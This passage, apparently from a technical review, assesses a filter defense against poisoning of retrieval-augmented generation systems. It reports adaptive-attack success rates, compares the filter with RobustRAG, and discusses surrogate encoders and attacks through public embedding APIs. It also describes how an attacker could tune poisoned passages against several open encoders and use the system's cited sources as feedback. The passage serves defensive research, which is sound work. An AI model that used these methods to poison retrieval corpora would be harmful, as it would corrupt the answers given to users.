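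To test an attacker who knows how the filter works, Quan and colleagues generated 50 candidate poisons for each query and simulated the filter to pick the one most likely to pass. They tried three selection methods, each aimed at a different step of the filter. The attack's success rate was 3% to 11%, little higher than for ordinary poisons. On MS MARCO, RobustRAG, a competing defense, did better, with a success rate of 3% to 4%.

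In this test, the attacker supposedly didn't know the operator's encoder and used BGE-M3 as a stand-in. But BGE-M3 is also the filter's default encoder, so the attacker had apparently guessed correctly. That makes the low success rate more impressive, since it didn't depend on keeping the encoder secret. But choosing among 50 finished passages is a very limited search compared with the 150,000 candidates Chang and colleagues scored for each query. The test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker optimized the text directly against the encoder.

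Quan and colleagues leave open the case in which the attacker can query the encoder. This case may be common, because they recommend choosing any ready-made open encoder, and an attacker can download the likely candidates. The filter worked about equally well with the four encoders they tried, keeping the attack success rate at 9% or lower. They present this as a strength, but it may also mean that the filter flags mostly the same passages whichever encoder it uses. If so, a poisoned passage that gets past the filter with one encoder might get past it with the others, and an attacker could tune the passage against all four at once.

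A hidden second retriever would have the same problem if the operator picked it from a short list of popular models. Keeping a model's weights private isn't enough either, since TROPT and Chang et al. both attacked OpenAI's model through its public API. The operator would have to hide which model the system uses, or train one that outsiders can't query.

A privately trained model is safer the more it differs from public ones. *SentAttack* gives a formal reason why a close copy is risky. If a surrogate's vector for every text lies within a small distance $\delta$ of the target's, the two models' similarity scores must also be close, differing by at most $2\delta$ for vectors of length one. Separately trained models don't meet this condition, especially for gibberish, but a lightly modified copy of a public model might nearly meet it.

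Even if the embedding model is well hidden, an attacker can learn something about it from the system's answers. If the system cites its sources, an attacker who can both add passages and ask questions can see which poisoned passages reached the language model and keep improving them. The operator could limit this by delaying new passages or restricting how often an account can add them, but neither measure would stop a poisoned passage that works on the first attempt.
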